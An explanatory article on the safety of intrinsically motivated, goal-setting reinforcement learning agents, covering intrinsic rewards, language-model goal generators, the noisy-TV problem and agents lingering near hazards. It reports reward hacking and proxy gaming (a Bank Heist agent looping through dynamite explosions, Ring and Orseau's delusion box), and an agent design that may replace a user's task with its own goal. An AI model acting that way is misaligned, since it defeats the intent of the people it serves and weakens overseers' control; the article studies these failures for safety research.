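# The safety of intrinsically motivated agents that set their own goals

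## What are agents that set their own goals, and how do they work?

Intrinsically motivated agents are artificial agents that learn, wholly or partly, from rewards they compute from their own experience, such as a reward for seeing something new or for getting better at a skill. Some also generate the goals they practise, and researchers call these autotelic agents, from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end). Research on intrinsically motivated agents began around 1990 in machine learning and robotics. Much of it was inspired by the way children explore and play, and it now includes systems whose goals come from a language model. Autotelic agents matter for AI safety because people normally tell a learning machine what they want through its reward and its task, and these agents can learn without being given either.

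### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state, which describes its situation, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state. A policy is the rule that gives an action for every state. A reward function assigns a number, called the reward, to each step, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the sum of rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less, so the quantity to maximise is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

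Suppose a robot arm sits at a table with three objects: a wooden block, a jar with a screw lid, and a battery-powered toy that moves around at random just out of the arm's reach. The state consists of the arm's joint angles and the objects' positions, and an action is a small movement of the gripper. An engineer who wants the jar open can write a reward of 1 for each step when the lid is off and 0 otherwise. This is an extrinsic reward, a training signal that people define for a task they want done. But an arm that starts by moving at random will hardly ever unscrew the lid, so it will get a long run of zeros, from which the learning algorithm can't tell which actions help.

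An intrinsic reward is a training signal that the agent computes from its own experience, such as surprise or learning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents it as a remedy for cases like the jar, where the extrinsic reward is sparse or missing, because the agent can still earn reward for generally useful things, such as learning about its world or building a set of skills. The learning algorithm can stay the same, since it learns to increase whatever reward it receives. Designers can add the two signals together or use only the intrinsic one.

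### The families of intrinsic reward

*What is Intrinsic Motivation?* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2007) divides intrinsic rewards into knowledge-based rewards, which the agent gets for learning about the world, and competence-based rewards, which it gets for learning to do things in the world. Later surveys use the same division.

Novelty is the simplest knowledge-based reward. The agent counts its visits to each state s, and in a simple version, the reward is 1/N(s), where N(s) is that count. The arm earns 1 point the first time the lid comes to rest upside down and 0.01 points the hundredth time. Counting fails with camera images because no two are ever quite the same, so designers replace the count with a statistical model that estimates how familiar an image is.

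Prediction-error curiosity also needs a forward model f, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The reward is the size of the prediction error, ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖, where s′ is the actual next state. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) points out that the literature often confuses this kind of surprise with novelty. A block in a colour new to the arm is novel even if it slides exactly as predicted, while a familiar block that suddenly slips from the gripper is surprising but not novel.

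As the forward model improves, its errors and the reward both shrink, so the agent moves on to something else. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) described this mechanism in terms of curiosity and boredom, and also identified its flaw. The battery toy's path contains irreducible noise, which is randomness the model can never learn to predict. The toy therefore keeps yielding reward forever, and the arm may end up doing nothing but watching it. This failure is now known as the noisy-TV problem.

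Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward improvement in prediction instead of error. In its simplest form, the rule for learning progress is reward = error before learning − error after learning. The agent then gets no long-run reward from the toy, because its predictions of the toy never improve, and none from a block whose motion it has already mastered. A more exact version, set out in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), measures how far a new observation shifts the agent's probabilities over the possible settings of its forward model (formally, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities after and before). Schmidhuber tested the idea in an artificial world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly regular. The forward model's error on the regular part fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration, though the world was tiny and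 random exploration is a weak baseline. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) later built a robotic version called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, described in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*.

Competence gain applies the same idea to skills. The reward is the agent's current success rate minus its success rate some attempts ago. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of a state that the agent has visited very often. A reward based on visit counts would give the agent nothing for returning there, but the state is still worth practising as long as the agent is getting faster or more reliable at reaching it.

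Another form of intrinsic motivation is empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence its future states. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005.

*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) traces the ambition behind these agents to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that one might teach a machine as one teaches a child, and to a 1969 paper which argued that only a machine able to learn could match the unlimited range of tasks humans can take on intellectually. Around 2000, the field of developmental robotics formed around this ambition. In 2004, Andrew Barto, Satinder Singh and Nuttapong Chentanez brought psychologists' distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic motivation into reinforcement learning.

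### The loop of an autotelic agent

An autotelic agent sets its own goals, whereas an agent driven only by novelty or prediction error has no goals and moves towards whatever yields reward. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) formally defines a goal as a pair (z, R), where z is a compact description of the goal and R is a function that measures progress towards it. For the goal "block in the left corner", z could be three coordinates, and R could return 0 when the block is within a centimetre of them and −1 otherwise.

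In each round of the loop, the agent first observes the table. Its goal generator then draws a goal z from the space of goals the agent can represent. In simple agents, an engineer defines this space in advance as every position of the block and the toy and every angle of the lid. More advanced agents build the space from experience, either by storing the states they have reached or by training a generative model on camera images and sampling new images as targets. Both methods keep the agent close to what it has already seen. Language lets it go further because words can be recombined. An agent that has learned "lift the block" and "open the jar" can form the new goal "lift the jar". It can also form impossible goals such as "open the block", which is one reason agents need to select among the goals they generate.

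Selection matters for a duller reason too. Most goals in a large space are trivial, impossible or too hard for now, and practice on them teaches nothing. Some agents prefer goals of intermediate difficulty, those they reach perhaps half the time, but chance defeats this rule: an agent can succeed half the time at a coin toss without having anything left to learn. Others favour rarely tried goals. A third option is competence gain, and Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, turned it into a formula. With N kinds of goal, the chance of practising kind i is

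p(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) × |LP(i)| / Σ|LP(j)|

where LP(i) is the recent change in the success rate on kind i, the sum runs over all N kinds, and ε is the share of practice that the agent spreads evenly over everything. Suppose the arm's success with the block has risen from 40 to 70 per cent and its success with the jar from 0 to 10 per cent, while every attempt to move the toy has failed, and let ε be 0.3. The arm will then give 62.5 per cent of its practice to the block, 27.5 per cent to the jar and 10 per cent to the toy. Because the formula takes the absolute value of the change, a skill that is getting worse also attracts practice, and the agent goes back to what it is forgetting.

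The agent then acts using a goal-conditioned policy, which takes both the state and the goal as input. The agent can therefore use one neural network for both "block in the left corner" and "lid off", and apply what it learns from one goal to the other. When the attempt ends, R computes the score, with no person involved.

The agent can also learn from failed attempts. If the arm aimed for the left corner but dropped the block in the middle of the table, the agent can relabel the attempt as a success at "block in the middle" and learn from that, which is called hindsight learning. Finally, the agent updates its policy and, in more advanced designs, how it represents goals, measures success and chooses what to practise next. Few systems learn all of these. In their survey, Colas and colleagues count as autotelic any agent that at least selects its own goals, even if engineers supplied everything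 else.

The agent in *CURIOUS* is of this modest kind. It controlled a simulated arm facing two cubes and could practise four kinds of goal, which the researchers had defined by hand: reaching a point, pushing a cube, picking up and placing a cube, and stacking one cube on the other. It learned them in that order, though nobody had prescribed it. In other runs, the researchers added up to seven impossible kinds of goal, each about pushing a cube that moved at random out of reach. An agent that chose its goals at random wasted practice on these, and the advantage of choosing by competence gain grew with their number. When the researchers shifted the arm's perception of one cube partway through training, the agent that chose by competence gain regained 95 per cent of its earlier performance after 43,000 episodes, while the one that chose at random took 78,000. These results are clear, but they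 concern an arm with four achievable skills in a world where the experimenters knew every possible goal before the run began.

### Language models as goal generators

Hand-defined goals limit an agent to what its engineers thought of. IMAGINE, an agent from 2020, was an early attempt to loosen this limit. It received descriptions of its behaviour from a simulated companion and recombined them into new goals. This method was shallow because it only swapped words. Language models made a richer version possible.

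In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) placed an agent called LMA3 in a text-only kitchen with furniture, tools and ingredients, and gave it no goals or rewards. ChatGPT had three roles. After each 25-step episode, it read the record and listed up to ten things the agent had achieved, which supplied the first goals. Later, it also used the previous episode and up to 60 goals the agent had already reached to propose a more ambitious goal, which it broke into two to four steps the agent knew. Its third role was to judge whether the agent had succeeded.

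In 10,000 episodes the agent collected about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions. Many must be near-duplicates, since "grab the apple" and "pick up the apple" count as two. The researchers also drew up 69 goals that a person might care about in such a kitchen and kept them from the agent. When they searched its memory with an error-free success detector, they found that it had discovered ways to achieve about 98 per cent of them. The skills were crude, stored sequences of actions that worked because the kitchen was identical every time. Compared with human labels on 100 episodes, the language model declared success in 9 per cent of the failures and missed 9 per cent of the successes. Its more ambitious proposals varied little, and nearly all were recipes of some sort. The researchers widened the range of goals for good by replacing eleven plain examples in the model's instructions with eleven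 more abstract ones. The agent went on to describe, and then practise, more diverse and abstract goals.

Open-ended learning means continuing to acquire new skills and knowledge without a fixed final task. Sigaud and colleagues propose that an observer considers a process open-ended if, at any time t, it will later produce something new to that observer. They refer to an observer deliberately, because observers can differ over what counts as new. An agent whose goals are to count to 10, then to 11, then to 12, and so on always has a new goal, so a naive observer would have to call it open-ended, while a more demanding observer would want the novelty to be interesting. An agent can also be autotelic without being open-ended, if it keeps choosing from the same short list of goals. In a kitchen with seven ingredients, LMA3 would probably stop producing anything new to a demanding observer before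 long. Nobody can settle the question by waiting, because the definition covers an infinite future, so Sigaud and colleagues suggest tracking the rate at which new goals appear and checking whether it falls toward zero.

### Three degrees of autonomy

People describe quite different machines as setting their own goals, and these machines raise different safety questions. Asking who sets the final goal and who sets the steps toward it helps to tell them apart.

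At the first degree, people assign the task. This group includes programs that play chess and Go, and agents that can pursue many goals but receive each one from their environment, as in the standard experiments on hindsight learning with simulated arms. Adding an intrinsic reward does not move an agent out of this group. If the arm earns a small bonus for novelty while it learns to open the jar, it is still learning a task that an engineer chose.

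At the second degree, people assign the task and the agent chooses its own sub-goals. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a high-level policy pursues an external reward by setting a series of targets for a low-level policy, such as gripping a jar, turning the lid and lifting it off. Many language-model agents work in a similar way. *The Shadow Self* (2026) describes HuggingGPT, in which a language model reads a user's request, plans a list of tasks and hands them to specialised models. It also describes Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, open-source projects that repeatedly generate goals, solve subtasks and prompt themselves to act again. These two belong to the second degree, even though they generate goals along the way, because they ordinarily start from an objective that a person has typed in.

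An agent at the third degree chooses its final goals. *CURIOUS* and LMA3 both qualify, as does the physical humanoid robot in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (2017), which generated its own goals in spaces of several hundred dimensions and chose among them by learning progress. The language-model agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) also qualifies. It is instructed to propose its own task, based on its long-term memory, whenever the user gives none. If the user does give a task, the agent may refine, modify or replace it. Replacing it would move the agent from the first degree to the third partway through a job. Language models that write problems to train themselves on, called self-proposed tasks, also belong at this end of the scale.

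The borders between the three degrees depend on what one counts as part of the agent. Agent57, a program that plays video games, picks how to mix extrinsic and intrinsic reward at the start of each episode. Its designers treated this as a technical device for shaping the reward. In their survey, Colas and colleagues observe that if the picking mechanism counts as part of the agent, then Agent57 is choosing its own goals. The three degrees also leave out a useful middle case. Sigaud and colleagues call an agent teachable if it has an internal goal generator that other agents, including people, can influence by demonstration, description, instruction or feedback.

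### Where human intent enters

In ordinary training, people express what they want through the reward function and the choice of task, then check the result against that task. For example, an engineer who wants an agent to open a jar can check whether the jar is open. Each of these steps can go wrong, and there is a large literature on badly specified rewards, but at each step someone has still written down a purpose that others can read.

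People still write the formula for an intrinsic reward, and the designers remain responsible for it. "Intrinsic" means only that the agent computes the reward from its own experience. The formula describes how to learn, but not what the learning is for. For example, a reward of 1/N(s), where N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, doesn't take into account whether a jar is open or broken. The agent may well receive a higher reward for breaking the jar, because it sees broken jars less often.

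The goal space is a second place where designers can express their intent, and how much intent it carries varies widely. The four kinds of goal in *CURIOUS* amount to a list of permitted activities. A generator that learns from experience has no such list. A language model used as the generator provides some guidance in another form, because it has absorbed much of what people tend to care about from their writing. Colas and colleagues chose ChatGPT for LMA3 for this reason, as a crude model of human interests and common sense, though it is doubtful how good a model it is. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared the goals that people and language models chose in a controlled learning task, and found that no model reproduced the range of human exploration and that different models had different habits. The goals LMA3 gave itself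 included tidying the kitchen by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer, but also "waste food". The second goal is harmless in a text game, but it shows that a goal can be intelligible to people, and come from a model of their interests, without being something they want.

That leaves checking the agent's behaviour afterwards, which is harder for these agents than for others. Colas and colleagues concede in their survey that the space of an autotelic agent's behaviours may quickly become intractable for the experimenter, and call this perhaps the most interesting feature of such agents. It is also the most awkward one for safety. Sigaud and colleagues prove that an open-ended process must generate an unbounded number of distinct things, because there is always something new to add to the count. Where those things are goals, no list that people approve in advance can cover them all. People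 therefore have to control how the agent generates goals, restrict what it may do in pursuit of any goal, or intervene while it is running.

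## Why do curious agents get stuck on noise, and has this been fixed?

Curiosity based on prediction error rewards an agent equally for errors that more experience would remove and errors caused by irreducible noise. Since 1991, researchers have been looking for a reward that depends only on what the agent can still learn.

### Two parts of a prediction error

Suppose an agent in state s takes action a. Let s′ be the state that follows, f the forward model's prediction of it, and m the true average of s′ over many repetitions. The error s′ − f is the sum of s′ − m and m − f. Squaring it and averaging over repetitions gives

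expected squared error = E[(s′ − m)²] + (m − f)²

where E stands for the average. The cross term drops out because s′ − m averages to zero. The first part is irreducible noise. It doesn't contain f, so no improvement in the model can change it. The second part is the model's own mistake, and learning can shrink it.

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, further divide the second part into variance and bias. Variance arises because the prediction depends on which examples the agent happened to see, and it falls as the agent sees more. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging over every possible training history, for instance because the network is too small to represent the dynamics. They argue that a curious agent should look for variance, but it can observe only the total error.

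Suppose an agent's reward is its squared prediction error, and it can either walk down a new corridor or look at a screen. In the corridor, the squared error is 8 on the first walk and halves each time, so the rewards are 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and so on. The screen shows either 0 or 2 with equal chance. The best possible prediction is 1, which is always off by 1, so every look gives a reward of 1. The corridor gives more reward than the screen for the first three walks, the same on the fourth, and less after that. Its total reward can never exceed 16, while the screen's total reaches 16 after 16 looks and keeps growing without limit.

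The screen can also keep the agent from ever reaching the corridor. Suppose the agent can switch the screen on anywhere, each walk takes one step, familiar ground gives no reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Watching the screen forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Three walks in the new corridor followed by a return to the screen are worth 8 + 3.6 + 1.62 + 7.29, or about 20.5, when the agent arrives there. If the corridor is six steps away, discounting reduces this to 10.9, which is still more than 10, so the agent should go. At seven steps it is 9.8, and the agent does better by staying, so it never learns about a place whose first reward is eight times as large as the screen's.

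Some designs base the reward on the logarithm of probability instead of squared error, but their agents still get stuck on noise. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define the reward as −log p, where p is the probability that the forward model gave to what then happened. With a perfect model, the average reward is the entropy of the transition, a measure of its randomness, so the agent seeks out the most random transitions it can find. They add that a perfectly regular process can attract the agent in the same way if a poor learning algorithm, a model that is too simple or a partial view of the scene makes the process unpredictable to it.

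### The television in the maze

For years the noisy-TV problem was mostly a thought experiment. Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, and did not see the problem in any of the games, so they built a three-dimensional maze to bring it out. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the one farthest from the goal. It could move forward, turn, or do nothing, and it received an extrinsic reward for reaching the goal. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal, while agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agents another action, which changed the channel at random.

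Small irrelevant details can dominate the error when a model predicts raw images, so these agents used a network to compress each image into a short list of numbers, called features. The forward model then predicted the features of the next image. The experiment compared random features, which come from a network with fixed random weights, and inverse-dynamics features, which come from a network that learns to work out which action the agent took between two successive images.

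The television drastically slowed learning with both kinds of features, although some runs eventually reached the goal consistently. Those recoveries are weaker evidence of resilience than they seem, because the agents were still receiving the extrinsic reward, which gave them a reason to return to the goal after finding it by chance. An agent trained on curiosity alone would not have had that reason.

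Inverse-dynamics features should filter out anything the agent doesn't influence, including a television that changes by itself. Its picture doesn't help the network work out what the agent did, so training doesn't push the network to represent it. This protection fails when the agent has a remote control, because a change of picture is then evidence that the agent pressed the button. The network compresses each image separately, so to detect a change it has to record something about which picture is showing before and after. Noise that the agent triggers therefore gets through the filter, and the forward model can't predict the resulting features because the next picture is random.

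### Random network distillation

One response is random network distillation, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). The agent predicts the output of a target network instead of what will happen next. The target network has fixed random weights and turns the current observation x into a list of numbers f(x). A second network, the predictor, is trained to reproduce that list on the observations the agent has collected so far. The intrinsic reward is the squared difference between the two lists. The numbers themselves have no meaning, but the predictor does well on observations like those it has trained on and badly on others, so its error works as a measure of novelty.

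This removes randomness from the answer, because the same image always gives the same f(x), whatever comes after it. It also removes the bias that comes from too simple a model, because the designers can choose a target that the predictor can imitate. The method did well in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are hundreds of steps apart. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and agents that received no game reward consistently found more than half of them.

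Distillation is weak when the supply of images is unlimited. Once the predictor has learned the ten pictures on a ten-channel television, they stop yielding reward, but an endless series of new pictures keeps yielding it because each has a definite answer that the predictor has not yet learned. *Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) tested this case with an agent that searched a maze for a red box and carried a television it could watch at any time. Each time it watched, it saw a new image of white noise. Distillation alone did poorly. An agent with no intrinsic reward averaged about 0.85 out of 1, and only one of the curious agents did better, with 0.9. That agent combined distillation with a memory of past surprises. A further network learned to reconstruct the agent's prediction errors, and the agent received reward only for errors that this network could not reconstruct. The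 margin is small and rests on five runs.

### Measuring what the agent could still learn

Other remedies keep the forward model and try to isolate the learnable part of its error. One uses an ensemble, a group of forward models that start from different random weights and learn the same task. The reward is the variance of their predictions. In a new corridor the predictions differ, because each model generalizes differently from the data it has seen. In front of the screen that shows 0 or 2, all the models should learn to predict the average, 1. That prediction is always wrong, but the reward is zero because every model makes it.

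This works only once the models have converged. If each had learned from its own n observations of the screen, their predictions would still scatter around 1 with a variance of 1/n. That variance is small for a single number, but a screen has thousands of pixels, and neural networks converge more slowly than simple averages. Training an ensemble also takes several times as much computation as training one model.

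Mavor-Parker and colleagues instead estimate the noise and subtract it. (*Aleatoric*, in their title, is the statistical term for irreducible randomness.) Their network has two outputs, a prediction of the next state and an estimate v of how far that prediction will miss because of noise. The reward is the squared error minus ηv, where η is a weight that the designers choose. With η = 1 and a correct estimate, the screen yields 1 − 1 = 0. In its simplest form, the quantity that the network minimises during training is

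½ × (squared error / v) + ½ × log v

The second term prevents the network from reducing its loss by labelling everything as noise. The loss is lowest when v equals the network's average squared error in that situation.

But that average includes error from every cause. If the agent has walked the corridor a few times and still predicts it badly, the network can record that error as noise, and the reward disappears while there is still something to learn. The network can also make the opposite mistake and treat noise as something the agent could learn. Mavor-Parker and colleagues concede that the method isn't guaranteed to subtract the noise cleanly, and that its estimates may become less reliable as the agent goes further into the unfamiliar territory it is meant to explore.

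Learning progress, Schmidhuber's remedy from 1991, avoids estimating the noise at all. Its drawback was the cost of measuring how much a large network had improved. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, offer a cheaper way, called learning progress monitoring. Alongside the forward model they train an error model, which predicts how large the forward model's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is

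expected log error before the update − log error now

With the random screen, the agent earns some reward while its forward model is still settling on its best prediction. After that, the two terms are equal on average, so the average reward is zero. In the corridor, reducing the error from 8 to 4 earns log 8 − log 4, or about 0.69. Reducing it from 0.08 to 0.04 earns the same amount, because the logarithm measures proportional improvement. An agent could therefore keep collecting reward for improvements too small to matter, at least until its error stopped shrinking.

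Hou and colleagues also prove that this reward is always at least a fixed multiple of the information gained, which is the shift in the agent's probabilities over the possible settings of its forward model. Under a further condition, the reward is zero exactly when the agent has learned nothing. They call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but the proof doesn't rule out a large reward for a small gain. It also assumes bell-shaped noise of the same strength everywhere, whereas a television produces noise in one place, and that noise need not be bell-shaped. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the reward is difficult to analyse without this assumption, and they rely on experiments for those cases.

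The most recent of these methods, from Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, is a refinement of ensembles. Their agent plans by imagining short sequences of about 15 steps inside its own model of the world. Ordinary disagreement rewards each imagined step separately, so a plan that passes the same poorly understood junction five times collects the reward five times, though the later visits would teach the agent much less. Conditional information gain subtracts whatever earlier steps in the plan would already have revealed. The reward for step t is

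log(disagreement at step t + noise level − part explained by earlier steps)

Suppose the disagreement is 4 and the noise level is 1. The first visit to the junction is worth log 5, or 1.61. By the formula, that visit explains 3.2 of the disagreement at an identical second visit, which leaves 0.8 and makes the second visit worth log 1.8, or 0.59. A step that tested something unrelated, with the same disagreement, would still be worth 1.61. A step in front of the random screen would be worth log 1, or 0, once the models agreed about it. Like the ensemble, the method depends on models that have settled. The computation needed for the subtraction also grows with the cube of the plan's length, so the method may not suit agents that look hundreds of steps ahead.

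### How well the remedies hold up

Hou and colleagues compared several methods in a simulation of a car in a valley. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent could also take an action that froze the car and replaced the agent's observations with random numbers.

| Method | Cells visited, no noise | Cells visited, with noise | Share lost |
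|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Subtracting estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Learning progress monitoring lost the least, but it also started from a lower level than the ensemble. With noise, it led the ensemble by 6 points, but its own results varied by about 15 points across five runs, so the order of the top two is uncertain. The collapse of inverse-dynamics features is clear, and it repeats the failure from the television maze in a setting with no images.

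In a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, learning progress monitoring reached 1,434 when one wall flickered with random pixels and 1,340 when standing idle produced a random photograph. It reached more places than any other method tested in both conditions, though another method was slightly ahead without noise. In a simpler test, where networks only had to predict pairs of handwritten digits, learning progress monitoring stopped rewarding both random and regular pairs after about 150 steps. The method that subtracts estimated noise took about 400 steps to do the same, and until then it rewarded the two kinds of pair differently, which would have drawn an agent towards the random ones for a time.

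Joseph and colleagues ran seven methods on twelve tasks, five of which had a source of noise that the agent could trigger. In three noisy grid worlds, where the agent had to find its way through rooms and use objects in the right order, distillation and the other methods not based purely on ensembles fell to almost no successes. Only conditional information gain and plain ensemble disagreement kept a substantial number, and conditional information gain had more on every task. Noise did less harm on a puzzle with nine buttons, where distillation kept most of its coverage. The best performer on that puzzle was a hybrid method that improved when the researchers added noise, which they say they can't explain.

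These results are hard to reconcile. Joseph and colleagues describe ensembles as immune to noise "by construction", yet the ensemble in the valley lost a third of its coverage, and plain disagreement also did worse in one of their own noisy tasks, a maze with a four-legged robot. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that noise barely affected their agent in grid worlds with four and six rooms, but the same method lost 60 per cent of its coverage when Hou and colleagues tested it. Distillation was supposed to remove the problem but fails whenever the supply of new pictures is unlimited. The results differ partly because the studies used different worlds, noise and underlying learning algorithms. Another reason may be that each comparison comes from a group presenting its own method, which that group knows best how to tune.

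Agents built to resist noise also tend to perform worse when there is none. In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, Mavor-Parker and colleagues' agent beat distillation and inverse-dynamics features when it could call up random photographs, but lost to both when it could not. *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Kim and Kim, 2024) proposes an agent with an adjustable setting and reports that the environments it does well in depend on that setting. Choosing the setting therefore requires knowing in advance how noisy the environment will be, which is hard to reconcile with an agent meant to explore it unaided.

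Researchers have partly fixed the problem. They know what the reward should measure, and several methods approximate it well enough to keep an agent from getting stuck on an artificial television in a small simulated world. Nobody has shown a method that does this in every environment without performing worse in other ways. The tests are also easier than real settings in one respect, because nearly all their noise comes from a single panel or button that is separate from anything worth learning. In a street or a kitchen, almost every image mixes random details with learnable ones.

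### When the agent can make its own stimulation

Burda and colleagues point out that an agent with a television and a remote control can reward itself without making any progress. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had already considered a more extreme version of this problem. They imagined how ideal agents with unlimited computing power would use a "delusion box", a device in the agent's world that lets it choose a program to rewrite its observations before it receives them. An agent whose reward arrives through its observations would set the box to show the highest reward at every step. An agent with a goal that judges success by its observations would set the box to show the goal achieved. They argued that an agent rewarded for correct prediction would also use the box, but an agent rewarded for gaining knowledge would not. The argument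 is purely theoretical, but it distinguishes rewards that are easy to confuse.

Suppose an agent can set the box to show a blank image or a series of fair coin tosses, or can leave the box off and study the room. If it earns 1 point for each correct prediction, the blank image gives it 1 point at every step forever. Nothing in the room can give it more, so it has no reason to study the room instead. Prediction-error curiosity rewards the agent for surprise. The blank image then gives it no reward, while each coin toss gives it one bit of surprise, however many tosses it has already seen, so it keeps watching the coin tosses.

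Information gain gives neither option any lasting value. The agent learns nothing from the blank image after the first look. It learns a little from the coin if it doesn't know at the start that the coin is fair. If it initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely, 1,000 tosses give it about 1,000 bits of surprise but only about 4 bits of information about the coin, and it would need some 3,000 more tosses to gain one more. The room is a better source of information as long as the agent can still learn from it at a reasonable rate. The agent can't observe the room while the box is on, so it misses information by using the box.

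Whether a knowledge-seeking agent gets stuck on noise depends on how knowledge is defined. Orseau's first formal treatment of these agents, also from 2011, covered worlds without randomness, where anything improbable is informative. In a random world, seeking improbable observations would send the agent back to the coin. In 2013, Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter replaced this rule with information gain in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* and proved that the resulting ideal agent does not treat noise as information.

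Real agents fall short of this ideal in ways that matter for the box. If an ideal agent chose a program that generates apparently random images, it could work out what the program would show next, and so would not be surprised. An agent with an ordinary neural network as its forward model could not predict the images, even though it had picked the program itself. Exact information gain is also intractable for large networks, so practical methods use ensembles or changes in error instead. A network with limited capacity may forget one corridor while it learns another, so an agent rewarded for learning progress could keep collecting reward by relearning each in turn. Even exact information gain doesn't measure whether something is worth knowing, so a screen that kept displaying new and perfectly learnable trivia would keep a knowledge-seeking agent watching for as long as the supply lasted.

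### Wasted time or a faulty proxy?

Most of the papers treat this as a problem of efficiency. The agent wastes time at the television and takes longer to learn, so engineers look for a better exploration bonus. The recoveries in the nine-room maze support this view to some extent.

The other reading is that prediction error is a proxy for how much the agent can learn, and that the agent, like optimisers generally, finds the cases where the proxy is inaccurate. If the agent were merely inefficient, the problem should shrink as it became more capable, but with a faulty proxy the problem should persist. An agent that is better at finding reward will find the television sooner, and, as the split of the error shows, even a perfect forward model does not reduce the reward it gets from the screen.

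The game *Bank Heist* is a small test case in which nobody deliberately built a trap. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks and avoids the police. Each time the car leaves a maze and returns, the banks reappear in random places. The car can also drop dynamite, and the agent's forward model can't predict when it will explode. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that an agent trained only on curiosity, with inverse-dynamics features, learned to drive in and out of the maze endlessly while dropping dynamite. It covered far less of the maze as training went on, but its game score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. When the researchers subtracted the estimated noise from the reward, the agent covered more of the maze but scored worse.

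The trap got stronger with training, which is evidence that the problem is more than inefficiency. The result also undermines the common practice of judging how well a curious agent has explored by its game score, which the agent never receives during training. In *Bank Heist*, researchers relying on the score would have preferred the agent that had stopped exploring.

A different kind of agent shows the same pattern under more controlled conditions. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that receives one goal, no extrinsic reward and no exploration bonus. They showed that the agent in effect rewards itself for reaching states whose internal descriptions resemble the goal's. When they altered the descriptions of a patch in one room to match the goal's, the agent visited that room far more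 often, and it often detoured through the patch even on runs where it later reached the real goal. The researchers planted this error themselves, so the experiment does not measure how often such errors arise naturally, but it does show an agent following its internal measure when that measure and the goal differ.

The noisy-TV problem is therefore an instance of optimising a proxy, though it does little harm in these experiments. The same flaw can appear wherever difficulty is used as a proxy for learning. For example, a language model that writes its own training tasks may produce questions that are hard only because they have no proper answer. How much harm the flaw does depends on what the agent must do to obtain its noise. Pressing a button on a television only takes time, but the car in *Bank Heist* obtains part of its noise by setting off explosives, and its reward has no term for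 what they destroy.

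## Do curious agents seek out danger?

Curiosity rewards contain no term for harm, so a deadly drop can be as rewarding to an agent as an open door. In video games, researchers have seen curious agents linger beside hazards and also avoid dying. The same kind of reward can produce either behavior, depending largely on what happens after the agent dies.

### Playing beside the skull

Burda and colleagues trained their distillation agent on *Montezuma's Revenge* with both points from the game and a novelty bonus, which was a network's error in imitating a fixed random network. Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with things that could kill it. It repeatedly jumped over a moving skull, passed between laser gates, and hopped on and off bridges that vanish. It behaved similarly in *Pitfall!*.

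The researchers tentatively suggest, without having tested it, that dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore make up little of the agent's past experience. The network would then have had less practice on them than on safe states, so the bonus for reaching them would stay higher. A recording of one episode fits this explanation. The bonus spiked four times when the agent lost a life and eight times when it narrowly escaped an enemy. But it also spiked when the agent picked up an object or got past a difficult obstacle, so the agent was earning reward for rare events in general, including dangerous ones.

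### Staying alive to avoid boredom

In their large Atari study, Burda and colleagues trained agents on prediction-error curiosity alone, with no game score. They also withheld the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the task. In *Breakout*, for example, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, an agent that earned 1 point for every step it stayed alive would get a high score without any curiosity. Without the end-of-game signal, death is an event like any other, "to be avoided only if it is boring".

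Dying was usually boring for the agents because it took them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well, so they learned to avoid it. In *Breakout*, every hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, while running out of lives restores the original wall. The agent kept the ball in play because that kept the pattern changing, and it scored points as a by-product.

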